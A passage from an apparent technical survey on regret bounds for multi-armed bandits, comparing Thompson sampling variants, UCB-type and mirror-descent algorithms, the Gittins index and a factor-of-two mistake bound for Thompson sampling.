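R*_T ≤ √(2KT).

Some agent therefore stays within this bound on every instance, stochastic or adversarial.

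The argument does not show that Thompson sampling with some fixed prior has this worst-case regret. It uses a different agent, TS_Q, for each prior Q, and the agent that attains the minimax regret may not be a Thompson sampling agent.

The theorem gives no guarantee for Thompson sampling with the least favourable prior either. Even a policy that is optimal under that prior can do badly on particular instances. In the one-round game, every policy is optimal under the uniform prior, including playing arm 1, which loses 1 on nine of the ten instances. The minimax agent is always among the optimal policies for the least favourable prior, but the theorem doesn't identify which one it is.

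Thompson sampling is also usually not an optimal policy for its own prior. In the symmetric two-armed problem with T = 10,000, the least favourable prior sets the gap to 0.0127 and makes the two assignments equally likely. Bather's policy is minimax for this problem, with a regret of 26.5. Thompson sampling with that prior has about a third more regret, by the same normal approximation that gives the 26.5. This is still far below √(2KT) = 200, and some prior may well keep Thompson sampling within the bound on every instance, but proving it requires analysing the agent directly on each instance.

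Solving the game by brute force isn't practical. With two arms and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 8 deterministic policies for two rounds, 128 for three and about two billion for five.

*Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) offers some guidance on choosing a prior when the agent sees every arm's reward after each round. For any prior, it splits the regret of Thompson sampling into the regret the agent would have if its prior were right and an excess that depends on what the adversary actually does. It suggests an equalising prior, under which every agent has the same regret, like the uniform prior in the one-round game. An equalising prior gives a lower bound on the minimax regret. If the excess is small, Thompson sampling with that prior gives a matching upper bound.

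### From the information ratio to an algorithm

Algorithms that match the bound came from mirror descent, which uses no prior. In each round, mirror descent samples an arm from a distribution q over the arms and uses the one reward it sees to estimate the losses of all the arms, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. It then shifts q toward arms with low estimated losses. The Bregman divergence of a potential F penalises large shifts, and a learning rate η sets how strong the penalty is. The standard bound for this method is

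regret ≤ diam(F)/η + (η/2) × (sum of the stability terms),

where a round's stability term measures the cost of noise in the loss estimates.

The diameter also appears in the Bayesian bound. Zimmert and Lattimore explained why by proving that the information ratio, measured with the same potential, is at most twice the largest stability term. A stability bound for mirror descent therefore gives a Bayesian regret bound. For the square-root potential, though, the usual mirror descent bound was √(8KT), twice the Bayesian one. They traced the difference to the loss estimator, which divides the observed loss by the probability of playing the arm. Subtracting 1/2 from the loss before dividing, and adding it back afterwards, reduces the largest squared loss from 1 to 1/4, which halves the regret bound.

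Their improved algorithm has a worst-case regret of at most √(2KT) + 48K. In the running example this is 927, slightly worse than the old bound of 894. The new bound is better only when T exceeds about 1,150 times the number of arms. They left open the converse problem of building an algorithm from a bound on the information ratio.

Lattimore and György (2020) solved this in *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio* by applying Sion's theorem to a single round instead of the whole game. Their agent keeps a distribution q, which it updates by mirror descent. In each round it chooses a sampling distribution and a loss estimator to minimise a one-round cost for the worst possible rewards and comparison arm. The cost is the round's regret plus the terms that the estimator adds to the mirror descent bound.

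By Sion's theorem, the smallest cost the agent can guarantee is no higher than if it knew the joint distribution of the rewards and the comparison arm, which acts as a prior for one round. Let r be the expected regret under this prior and G the expected divergence between the posterior and the prior. If the problem has a bounded information ratio, the agent can sample so that r² ≤ βG. The best estimator makes the remaining terms at most −G/η. The cost of the round is then at most

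r − G/η ≤ √(βG) − G/η ≤ ηβ/4,

where the last step takes the value of G that makes the expression largest. Adding up T rounds gives

regret ≤ diam(F)/η + ηβT/4 = √(β × diam(F) × T) for η = 2√(diam(F)/(βT)).

This bound is the same as the Bayesian one, but it holds for an explicit agent on every reward table. For K-armed bandits, β = √K and diam(F) ≤ 2√K, so the bound is √(2KT) with a learning rate of √(8/T), or 0.028 in the running example.

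The agent still has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. The estimator assigns a value to every possible reward, so if rewards can be any number between 0 and 1, the problem has infinitely many variables. Standard convex optimisation software can solve it when there are finitely many outcomes. For K-armed bandits, Lattimore and György guessed that an unbiased estimator would be enough and that the agent could sample directly from q. After a long search with computer algebra, they found a formula for the estimator that gives an efficient algorithm with a worst-case regret of at most √(2KT), without the extra 48K.

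Other work keeps the Bayesian form of the agent but drops the prior. In *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, Xu and Zeevi (2023) have the agent solve an optimisation problem in each round to generate an "algorithmic belief", then act on the posterior from that belief. The objective is the algorithmic information ratio, which bounds any algorithm's regret on a particular instance. They report that their bandit algorithm performs well in simulations with stochastic, adversarial and changing rewards.

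*Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) develops this line of work for kernel bandits, in which similar actions have similar mean rewards. The analyst chooses what is worth learning, such as the best action or the whole environment. The framework also covers some forms of reinforcement learning.

### Other feedback, changing environments and reinforcement learning

The minimax theorem makes no assumption about feedback, so a bound on the information ratio is enough to bound the minimax regret of a new problem. In the cops and robbers game, the agent sees the rewards of all the arms except the one it played. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that Thompson sampling's information ratio in this game is at most 2, which gives a minimax regret of at most √(2T ln K), or 215 in the running example. In other games the agent sees only indirect signals about its losses, and Thompson sampling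 can have regret proportional to T. For some of these games, Lattimore and Szepesvári modify Thompson sampling's probabilities and apply the same theorem.

For bandits whose best arm changes over time, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) bounds the regret per round in terms of the entropy rate (entropy per round) of the sequence of best arms. Changes that affect all arms equally don't add to this entropy. In one of the paper's simulations, two arms share a rapid fluctuation and each also has a slower one of its own. The best arm changed only five times in 1,000 rounds, and the regret of the tested algorithms depended on the slower fluctuations but not on the shared one.

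With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and exactly five changes of the best arm at unknown times, the entropy is at most 54.6 nats and the regret bound is 1,651, about five times the bound for a fixed best arm. For a fixed number of arms, S changes give a bound of order √(ST), up to logarithmic factors. Min and Russo also review a duality between random and adversarial changes that extends bounds of this kind to adversarial environments.

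In reinforcement learning, an action affects the state of the environment as well as the immediate reward. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimax theorem for problems with a finite horizon. The theorem requires the set of possible environments to be compact, and each policy's regret to be bounded and vary continuously with the environment. If there are finitely many states, actions and environments, bounded regret is enough.

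They then use known Bayesian bounds for Thompson sampling: the entropy bound for K-armed bandits, Dong and Van Roy's bound for linear bandits, and a bound of order √(KT ln N) for contextual bandits with N possible environments. Like the original argument, the proofs of the resulting worst-case bounds show that an agent exists but don't construct it.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the information ratio for episodic problems, with an episode in place of a round. The information can be about different learning targets, such as the optimal policy or the full model of the environment. An episode gives at least as much information about the full model as about the optimal policy, so the full model's ratio is no higher, but its entropy is at least as large. If the model can vary continuously, its entropy is typically infinite and the bound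 is useless. With the optimal policy as the target, a finite set of policies still gives a finite bound as long as the ratio is finite.

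## Choosing an algorithm that meets the rate without a prior

The minimax theorem guarantees that some agent keeps its regret within √(2KT) on every instance, but an evaluator comparing a Bayesian agent with a prior-free one needs an algorithm they can run. Several are available, with different worst-case bounds and assumptions. Some need T in advance, and some lose their guarantee when rewards don't come from fixed distributions.

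### UCB1 and MOSS

UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, plays each arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is its average reward plus a bonus of √(2 ln t/n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the arm has been played. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) uses ln T instead of ln t, which simplifies the analysis but requires knowing the horizon T in advance.

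The same calculation shows why UCB1's bound contains a logarithm and why MOSS's does not. Write the bonus as √(b/n) and suppose that every average lies within one bonus of its true mean. The best arm's index is then at least μ*, while an arm with gap Δ has an index of at most μ* − Δ + 2√(b/n). The agent plays the inferior arm only while 2√(b/n) ≥ Δ, so it stops after about 4b/Δ² pulls. Hence Δ_a√N_a ≤ 2√b for every arm, and by Cauchy–Schwarz

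regret = Σ_a (Δ_a√N_a) × √N_a ≤ 2√b × Σ_a √N_a ≤ 2√(bKT).

The bonus must also be large enough to keep the averages within range. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n rewards falls short of its mean by √(b/n) or more with probability at most e^(−2b). If this happens to the best arm, the agent may stop playing it and lose up to Δ in every remaining round. UCB1 sets b = 2 ln t, which makes the probability at most 1/t⁴, so failures add only a constant number of pulls per arm. But this choice of b turns 2√(bKT) into √(8KT ln T), or 2,714 in the running example. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, quote the full bound on a fixed instance as

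8 Σ_a (ln T)/Δ_a + (1 + π²/3) Σ_a Δ_a.

Including the constant raises the worst-case figure to 2,792.

MOSS uses b = ln⁺(T/(Kn)), which shrinks as an arm gets more pulls. Suppose the agent gives up on the inferior arms after n pulls each, and let y = Kn/T be the share of the horizon this takes. The gap at which it gives up is Δ = 2√(ln(1/y)/n), so the regret is about

K × n × Δ = 2√(KT) × √(y ln(1/y)) ≤ 1.22√(KT),

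because y ln(1/y) is never more than 1/e. The logarithm is large only for arms with few pulls, and those arms have not yet cost much. In the running example the worst gap is 0.104, each arm gets about 368 pulls, and the regret is about 384.

The smaller bonus makes the best arm's index more likely to fall too low. The index drops Δ below the arm's mean at some point with probability of order K/(TΔ²), ignoring a logarithmic factor that does not affect the rate. Such a drop could leave the agent on an arm with gap Δ for the rest of the run, adding up to ΔT regret, so the expected regret from these drops is of order K/Δ. If Δ is at least √(K/T), this is at most √(KT). If Δ is smaller, even playing the wrong arm in every round would give regret below √(KT).

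The constant from Bubeck and Liu's proof also applies to MOSS, whose worst-case regret is at most 14√(KT), plus K for the first pull of each arm. In the running example this bound is 4,437, compared with 2,792 for UCB1, and it stays higher than UCB1's until T reaches about 25 billion. The rough figure of 384 suggests that most of the constant is slack in the proof.

MOSS needs T, and it can do worse than UCB1 when one arm is close to the best and the others are far behind. With T = K³, one gap of 1/K and all the others equal to 1/2, the failure cost K/Δ is K², while UCB1's regret is of order K ln T. For 100 arms and a million rounds these are 10,000 and about 1,400, before constants. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-Time Regret of Thompson Sampling Algorithms for Exponential Family Multi-Armed Bandits*, list three successors that address these weaknesses:

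- Anytime MOSS (Degenne and Perchet, 2016) does not need T.
- KL-UCB++ (Ménard and Garivier, 2017) needs T, and it combines the √(KT) rate with the Lai–Robbins constant on a fixed instance.
- AdaUCB (Lattimore, 2018) does the same for Gaussian rewards, and its regret on any instance is never more than a constant factor above UCB1's bound.

### Exp3 and Tsallis-INF

UCB1 and MOSS average past rewards, which makes sense only if an arm's future rewards resemble its past ones. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF use mirror descent, and their bounds hold for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. Both keep an estimate L̂_a of each arm's total loss. When the agent plays arm a, it adds the observed loss, divided by the probability of playing a, to L̂_a. The other estimates don't change.

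Exp3 plays arm a with probability proportional to exp(−ηL̂_a), which is mirror descent with the potential Σ_a p_a ln p_a. The diameter of this potential is ln K and each stability term is at most K, so the standard mirror descent bound gives

regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2 = √(2KT ln K) for η = √(2 ln K/(KT)).

In the running example this is 679. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey also gives a version whose learning rate falls over time. This version does not need T, and its bound is 2√(KT ln K), or 960.

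Exp3 with a fixed learning rate η learns slowly even on easy instances. It plays all the arms with similar probabilities until an inferior arm's estimated loss is about 1/η above the best arm's. With a gap of Δ this takes about 1/(ηΔ) rounds, each adding roughly Δ to the regret, so the regret is about 1/η, or 147, whatever the gap.

Tsallis-INF, from Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, replaces Exp3's potential with the square-root potential from the Bayesian proof of √(2KT). The diameter and the stability term are then both at most 2√K, and their product is 4K instead of K ln K. In round t the algorithm plays arm a with probability

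p_a = t/(L̂_a − x)²,

where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The learning rate of 1/√t is already built into this formula, so the algorithm doesn't need T. Its worst-case regret is at most 4√(KT), or 1,265 in the running example. This is √2 times the √(8KT) bound for a known horizon. Like the Bayesian bounds, it improves on Exp3's bound only from 55 arms on. If the algorithm subtracts 1/2 from each loss before dividing, as Zimmert and Lattimore proposed, the leading term falls to 2√(KT), less than 15 times the minimax lower bound.

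Tsallis-INF also has logarithmic regret on stochastic arms. After t rounds, the estimated loss of an arm with gap Δ is about Δt above the best arm's, so the agent plays it with probability near 1/(Δ²t). The expected regret from that arm is then about 1/(Δt) in that round, which adds up to about (ln T)/Δ over the run. With the improved loss estimates, Zimmert and Seldin prove a leading constant within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins bound when mean rewards are close to 1/2. They also study a family of potentials ranging from a logarithmic one to Exp3's entropy, with the square root in the middle. The square root is the only one for which the same learning rate is optimal for both stochastic and adversarial rewards.

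The constant in the bound depends heavily on the proof. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a short proof that covers both kinds of rewards, but its adversarial bound is 32√((K − 1)T), or 9,600 in the running example. That is barely below 10,000, the most any agent could lose. The textbook's logarithmic bound also assumes a single best arm.

Earlier work had tried to detect whether the environment was stochastic or adversarial. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) gave an algorithm that treats the arms as stochastic and switches permanently to an adversarial algorithm if the data contradict this. It needs to know T in advance, and its adversarial bound has extra logarithmic factors. Tsallis-INF removes both drawbacks for expected regret. Auer and Chiang (2016) showed that no algorithm can achieve both the optimal stochastic rate and the optimal high-probability adversarial bound.

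Zimmert and Seldin also constructed environments in which UCB1 and Thompson sampling have almost linear regret, by keeping the gaps between the arms fixed while the overall level of reward moves up and down. Suppose, for example, that two arms give rewards of 1 and 0.9 in high phases and 0.1 and 0 in low phases. In the first high phase, an agent plays arm 1 900 times and arm 2 100 times. In the low phase both averages fall, and after about 1,200 rounds both are 0.5, with 2,025 total pulls of arm 1 and 180 of arm 2. When rewards rise again, 100 more pulls of each arm raise arm 2's average to 0.64 but arm 1's only to 0.52. An agent that chooses by averages then plays the worse arm for the rest of the phase. Tsallis-INF avoids this because it estimates what each arm would have lost in every round, so a shift common to all arms cancels out.

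### Thompson sampling with a fixed prior

Thompson sampling can also serve as a reference algorithm. The agent starts from a fixed, uninformative prior, because an informative one can mislead it. The evaluator judges it by its worst-case regret, to which the information-ratio bounds don't apply.

Agrawal and Goyal give each Bernoulli arm the uniform prior Beta(1,1) and prove a worst-case regret bound of order √(KT ln T). Their earlier analysis had implied only a bound that grows as T^(2/3). They show that the expected number of plays of an arm with gap Δ is of order (ln T)/Δ², as it is for UCB1, and the worst-case bound follows in the same way. The coin-toss step extends the bound to all rewards between 0 and 1.

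The conference version of *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* adds a bound for Gaussian priors. The agent treats rewards as normal with variance 1, so after n pulls of an arm it samples that arm's mean from a normal distribution centred near the arm's average reward, with variance about 1/n. The algorithm's worst-case regret is of order √(KT ln K), and a matching lower bound shows that no better analysis could remove the logarithmic factor.

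In 2022, Jin and colleagues lowered the regret bound for Beta priors and Bernoulli rewards to order √(KT ln K) and proved that the same algorithm attains the Lai–Robbins constant. They have no matching lower bound, so the worst-case rate with Beta(1,1) priors is between √(KT) and √(KT ln K).

### Draws that are too low and too high

Thompson sampling can go a long time without playing the best arm after unlucky early rewards. Suppose the best arm has mean 0.6, and the agent already knows that the other arm has mean 0.5. There is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the best arm's first ten rewards are all 0. Its posterior is then Beta(1,11), and a draw from it exceeds 0.5 with probability 1/2,048, so the agent plays the worse arm for about 2,000 rounds on average before it tries the best arm again. Agrawal and Goyal's proof centres on these waits. If p is the probability that a draw for the best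 arm exceeds a threshold between the two means, the agent plays the worse arm at most 1/p − 1 times on average before it returns to the best one.

The difficulty is that the wait can grow faster than the probability of such bad luck shrinks. In this table, rewards are normal and the posterior has the same variance as the average reward. For a best arm whose average is z standard errors below its true mean, the table gives the probability density of z multiplied by the expected number of rounds until a posterior draw exceeds the true mean.

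| z | Chance that a draw exceeds the true mean | Density × expected wait | The same with a wider posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

The product in the third column keeps rising, so the expected wait is infinite. The proofs use a threshold slightly below the true mean, which makes the expected wait finite but leaves a factor of √(ln T). *MOTS* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that the standard way of splitting the regret cannot avoid this factor for Gaussian posteriors. The 2022 paper changed the split by setting aside the runs in which the best arm's average falls below a lower confidence limit. These runs are so rare that they add little to the regret even if every remaining round in them is lost. This replaced ln T with ln K without changing the algorithm.

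The remaining √(ln K) factor comes from overly high draws for the inferior arms. After 1,000 pulls of an arm, a draw from its Gaussian posterior has a standard deviation of 0.032. The largest of nine such draws is on average 0.047 above the mean, and the largest of 999 is 0.10 above it. The agent plays the good arm only when its draw exceeds all the others, so with many arms the agent keeps missing gaps that it has enough data to detect.

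### Clipped and altered samples

MOTS corrects both errors. It draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/(ρn), where ρ is a constant between 1/2 and 1, so the draws spread more widely than the posterior. The last column of the table uses ρ = 0.7, and the product now falls as z grows. MOTS then replaces any draw above

average + √((α/n) ln⁺(T/(Kn)))

with that value, where α is at least 4. This is the MOSS index with a larger bonus. In the running example with α = 4, the limit is 0.30 above the average after 100 pulls and 0.07 after 500. From 1,000 pulls on, no draw can exceed the average.

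Jin and colleagues prove that MOTS has worst-case regret of order √(KT) when the reward noise has tails no heavier than a standard normal distribution's, which covers all rewards between 0 and 1. It was the first variant of Thompson sampling to reach this rate. Because of its wider draws, the asymptotic constant in its regret on a fixed instance is 1/ρ times the best possible for Gaussian rewards. A second version, MOTS-J, draws from a Rayleigh distribution and achieves both the √(KT) rate and the best asymptotic constant, but only for Gaussian rewards. Both versions need to know T to set the clipping limit.

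The 2022 paper introduced ExpTS, which handles one-parameter exponential families, a class that includes Bernoulli, Gaussian, Poisson and exponential rewards. After n pulls with average m, its draw θ exceeds any z above m with probability

P(θ ≥ z) = ½ exp(−(n − 1) × D(m‖z)),

where D is the divergence between the reward distributions with those means. The lower tail has the same form. For an arm with 60 successes in 100 pulls, one draw in ten exceeds 0.69, compared with 0.66 under the Beta posterior. The heavier tail shortens the waits after bad luck. ExpTS has a worst-case bound of order √(KT ln K), attains the Lai–Robbins constant and doesn't need T.

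Its successor ExpTS+ removes the logarithm by exploring less. For each arm, it uses a random draw with probability 1/K and the plain average otherwise. The factor 1/K offsets the K − 1 chances of a misleading draw in each round, one from each inferior arm. ExpTS+ reaches order √(KT) and the Lai–Robbins constant for the whole class, without needing to know T. Unlike that of ExpTS, its regret on some instances can exceed UCB1's bound by more than a constant factor.

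ExpTS and ExpTS+ no longer sample from a posterior, and each draw requires solving an equation in D, which is slow for Bernoulli rewards. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Thompson Sampling with Less Exploration is Fast and Optimal*, showed that the ordinary posterior is enough. Their algorithm, ε-TS, uses a posterior draw for each arm with probability ε and the arm's average otherwise. For ε between 1/K and 1, its worst-case regret is of order

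√(KT × ln(eKε)),

plus at most twice the sum of the gaps. With ε = 1 the algorithm is plain Thompson sampling and the bound is √(KT ln K), up to a constant. With ε = 1/K the logarithm equals 1 and the rate is √(KT). For ten arms, the agent then uses on average one posterior draw per round. The theorem covers Bernoulli, Gaussian, Poisson and Gamma rewards, and the algorithm attains the Lai–Robbins constant for every ε in the range. In the paper's experiments, ε-TS had lower regret than MOTS, ExpTS+, KL-UCB++ and plain Thompson sampling, and it ran much faster.

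### Variants from 2025 and 2026

More recent algorithms mostly accept a logarithmic factor in the bound in exchange for some other advantage. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) computes each arm's selection probability directly, without posterior draws. An arm with n pulls and average m gets a weight of exp(−(n − 1) × D(m‖m′)), where m′ is the highest average. The worst-case bound is of order √(VKT ln K), where V is a variance that the algorithm adapts to, so the guarantee improves when rewards are nearly constant. The algorithm also attains the Lai–Robbins constant.

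Wang (2026), in *MINTS*, puts a prior only on which arm is best. The agent weighs each arm a by its prior probability times the highest likelihood of the data under any set of means for which a is best. With a uniform prior, the expected regret is at most of the order of the smaller of √(KT ln K) and Σ_a (ln T)/Δ_a, plus the sum of the gaps. Wang also shows that, for Gaussian rewards, the regret divided by ln T almost surely approaches the Lai–Robbins constant. MINTS is most useful when the agent knows something about the problem's structure, for example that mean rewards rise and then fall along an ordered list of prices.

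These rules can assign quite different probabilities to the same arm, given the same data. Suppose two arms have 100 pulls each, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. Thompson sampling with Beta(1,1) priors plays the second arm with probability 0.08, and the Maillard rule plays it with probability 0.12. MINTS, with a Gaussian likelihood of standard deviation 1/2, plays it with probability 0.27.

*Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-SA, an algorithm for reward models without a convenient posterior. TS-SA keeps a running parameter estimate for each arm. After each reward, it moves the estimate in the direction that makes the reward more likely, adds noise, and averages the result with the old estimate. It then draws from a normal distribution around the estimate, and does not store past rewards. Its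 worst-case regret is of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, under smoothness and concavity conditions on the likelihood, and its settings depend on T.

### Picking a reference

For a Bayesian agent that already uses Thompson sampling on stochastic arms, ε-TS with ε = 1/K is the easiest comparison. It doesn't need to know T and reuses the posterior updates, so any difference in regret comes from the prior or the amount of exploration. But its theorem doesn't specify the constant in the rate. An evaluator who needs a numerical guarantee can use Exp3 for a few arms or Tsallis-INF for many. Lattimore and György's algorithm has a smaller upper bound on its regret than either, √(2KT) or 447, but it needs to know T. If the reward level may drift, only the algorithms with an adversarial guarantee are safe references.

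| Algorithm | Worst-case rate | Needs T | Rewards covered | Regret on a fixed instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | √(KT ln T) | No | Stochastic, 0 to 1 | Logarithmic, above the Lai–Robbins constant |
| MOSS | √(KT) | Yes | Stochastic, 0 to 1 | Logarithmic, sometimes far above UCB1's |
| Exp3 | √(KT ln K) | Only with a fixed learning rate | Any sequence, 0 to 1 | Order √T with a fixed learning rate |
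| Tsallis-INF | √(KT) | No | Any sequence, 0 to 1 | Logarithmic, within a factor of 2 of Lai–Robbins for means near 1/2 |
| Thompson sampling, Beta(1,1) | √(KT ln K) or better | No | Bernoulli; 0 to 1 with coin tosses | Lai–Robbins constant |
| Thompson sampling, Gaussian | √(KT ln K), tight | No | Stochastic, 0 to 1; Gaussian | Lai–Robbins constant for Gaussian rewards |
| MOTS | √(KT) | Yes | Stochastic with light tails | 1/ρ times the Gaussian constant |
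| ExpTS | √(KT ln K) | No | One-parameter exponential families | Lai–Robbins constant |
| ExpTS+ | √(KT) | No | One-parameter exponential families | Lai–Robbins constant |
| ε-TS, ε = 1/K | √(KT) | No | Bernoulli, Gaussian, Poisson, Gamma | Lai–Robbins constant |
| Maillard sampling (2025) | √(KT ln K) | No | One-parameter exponential families | Lai–Robbins constant |
| MINTS | √(KT ln K) | No | Stochastic with light tails | Logarithmic; Lai–Robbins constant for Gaussian rewards |

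## Judging a Bayesian agent when its prior is right

A prior-free reference algorithm is useful when the evaluator does not know where the instances come from. If they come from the agent's own prior, the evaluator can draw many instances from that prior, run the agent on each and average the regret. For Thompson sampling, the expected value of this average is at most √(2KT), or 447 in the running example. If the measured average exceeds that bound by more than sampling error can explain, either the code has a bug or the instances do not follow the prior.

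A regret below the bound of 447 is weak evidence that an agent is good. Take ten Bernoulli arms with independent uniform priors, and an agent that pulls each arm ten times and then plays the arm with the most successes for the remaining 9,900 rounds. The first 100 rounds add an expected regret of 0.41 each, or 41 in total. The chosen arm has an expected mean of 0.869, compared with 0.909 for the best arm, so the later rounds add another 399. The total of 440 is below the bound, although this agent never corrects a wrong choice and its regret grows in proportion to T. With thirty pulls per arm, the same agent has a regret of 255.

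A more informative comparison is with the lowest Bayesian regret that any agent can achieve under the same prior.

### The Bayes-optimal agent

The agent that achieves this minimum is the ideal planner, which works backwards from the last round. For Bernoulli arms with Beta priors, its state s is the list of success and failure counts. Let m_a be the posterior mean of arm a, and let V_n(s) be the largest expected total reward over the last n rounds. Then V_0 = 0 and

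V_n(s) = max over a of [m_a + m_a V_{n−1}(s after a 1 from a) + (1 − m_a) V_{n−1}(s after a 0 from a)].

Suppose two rounds are left, arm 1 has one success and one failure, and nobody has tried arm 2. Both arms have a posterior mean of 1/2. If the agent plays arm 2 and succeeds, that arm's mean rises to 2/3 and the agent plays it again. If it fails, the agent switches to arm 1. The expected total reward is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.083. If the agent plays arm 1 first, a success raises that arm's mean only to 3/5, and the expected total is 1.05. The agent therefore plays the untried arm. Randomising would not help, because a random choice between two arms is worth the average of their values.

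With two uniform priors, the better arm has an expected mean of 2/3, so the lowest possible Bayesian regret is 2T/3 − V_T. For T = 3 this is 0.333, while Thompson sampling's regret is 0.424, 27 per cent more. The same recursion gives Thompson sampling's regret if we replace the maximum over arms with an average weighted by its probability of choosing each arm. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, recommends this exact calculation over simulation for evaluating any agent on a problem small enough to allow it.

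The difficulty is the number of states. When T = 100, there are about 4.6 million for K = 2 and about 1.7 billion for K = 3. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the growth as order T^(2K). Jacko quotes Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

Jacko shows that, for two arms, computers can nevertheless solve much larger problems than researchers commonly believe. To find the optimal regret, a program needs to store the values for only one round at a time, which is at most 177,000 numbers for T = 100 and 168 million for T = 1,000.

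A problem with ten arms and 10,000 rounds is still far too large, so an evaluator has to use a smaller version. Jacko finds that comparisons between agents come out differently at moderate horizons than at the small ones common in academic papers, so an agent that does well over 20 rounds may not do well over 1,000.

### The Gittins index

The optimal agent is much easier to compute under a different objective, in which the planner plays forever and discounts a reward t rounds from now by a factor of γ^t, where γ is below 1. By Gittins's theorem, the optimal agent always plays the arm with the highest index, a number that depends only on that arm's own record.

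We can define the index by asking how good a known arm would have to be to compete with the uncertain one. It is the mean λ of a known arm at which the planner is indifferent between playing the known arm for ever and trying the uncertain arm first, with the option of switching later. As a formula,

index = max over τ of E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t X_t] / E[Σ_{t<τ} γ^t],

where X_t is the reward of the arm's pull number t, counted from 0, and τ is any rule for when to stop pulling, after at least one pull.

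For γ = 0.9, an untried arm with a uniform prior has an index of 0.70, although its mean is 0.5. The extra 0.20 is the value of the option to keep the arm if it turns out good and drop it if not. One success raises the index to 0.80, and one failure lowers it to 0.50.

The theorem requires the arms to be independent under the prior, so that pulling one arm does not change another's index. An arm's state must also stay the same while the agent plays other arms. Discounting must be geometric and the horizon infinite, so that future rewards are weighted the same way from every round. With a fixed horizon, the agent has fewer rounds left to exploit a discovery each time it plays another arm, and a single number per arm is no longer enough to determine the best choice. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2026) notes that Richard Bellman had already found an optimal index policy for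 a discounted bandit problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the method does not extend to contextual bandits, where computing the optimum is provably intractable.

Discounting also makes the agent willing to stop learning, so it can settle on a worse arm forever, as Michael Rothschild proved in 1974.

This can happen when arm 1 has a known mean of 0.6, arm 2 has a uniform prior, and γ = 0.9. The agent starts with arm 2, because that arm's index of 0.70 is above 0.6. If the first pull fails, the index falls to 0.50 and the agent moves to arm 1. It learns nothing about arm 2 by pulling arm 1, so it never goes back. With probability 0.08, arm 2 is better than arm 1 and fails on its first pull. Averaged over the prior, these cases alone add 0.0107 to the regret in every round, or 107 over 10,000 rounds. After about 35,000 rounds, the regret from these cases exceeds the √(2KT) bound that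 Thompson sampling satisfies.

With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty rounds away is worth half a per cent of its undiscounted value, so by its own standard the agent is right to give up. The discounted optimum is therefore a poor benchmark for total regret over T rounds. With a badly chosen discount factor, the "optimal" agent can lose far more than a simple heuristic.

### A factor of two in mistakes

In 2014, Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala conjectured that Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as any other agent, and proved it for two arms. Sellke and Gregory Valiant extended the result to any number of independent arms, finite or countably infinite, and credit the proof to an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An evaluator can use the bound without dynamic programming.

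The factor of 2 already appears in a single round. Let q_i be the probability that arm i is best. Playing the arm most likely to be best is a mistake with probability 1 − max q_i, while Thompson sampling makes a mistake with probability 1 − Σ q_i². If one of two arms is best with probability 0.99, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0198. Their ratio approaches 2 as the larger q_i approaches 1, so no smaller factor can hold in general.

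The proof for longer horizons works by induction on the number of rounds left. Write M_n for the fewest expected mistakes that any agent can make in n rounds from the current posterior, and M_n(i) for the fewest after a free observation of arm i. The key step is the inequality

M_{n+1} ≥ ½(1 − Σ q_i²) + Σ q_i M_n(i).

Thompson sampling's expected mistakes over n + 1 rounds are 1 − Σ q_i² plus the q-weighted average of its expected mistakes over the remaining n rounds. Doubling the inequality and subtracting this expression cancels the first-round terms. Twice the optimum minus Thompson sampling's expected mistakes is therefore at least the average of the same difference with n rounds left, which is nonnegative by the induction hypothesis.

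To prove the inequality, Sellke and Valiant compare two agents on the same instance. The first plays some arm a and then acts as well as it can for n more rounds. The second has n rounds and a free observation of arm i. It saves the observation, plays a, and then copies the first agent. When the first agent first plays arm i, the second uses the saved observation instead of a round. The second agent's n plays are the first agent's n + 1 plays with one removed, either a play of i or, if the first agent never played i, the last play. The second agent makes exactly one fewer mistake if the removed play was a mistake, and the same number otherwise.

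It remains to show that the removed play is a mistake often enough when i is drawn as Thompson sampling would draw it. Let X be the true instance and Y an independent draw from the posterior, with i the best arm in Y. X and Y have different best arms with probability 1 − Σ q_i², and by symmetry Y's best arm is the better of the two in half of those cases. Suppose Y's best arm is the better one but the removed play was correct. Swap between X and Y every arm that the first agent never played. The agent has no observations of those arms, and the arms are independent, so the swap does not change any probabilities. After the swap, the best arm in the true instance is one that the first agent never played, and the removed play is a mistake. Each such case therefore has an equally probable counterpart in which the removed play is a mistake, and these counterparts do not overlap with the cases already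 counted.

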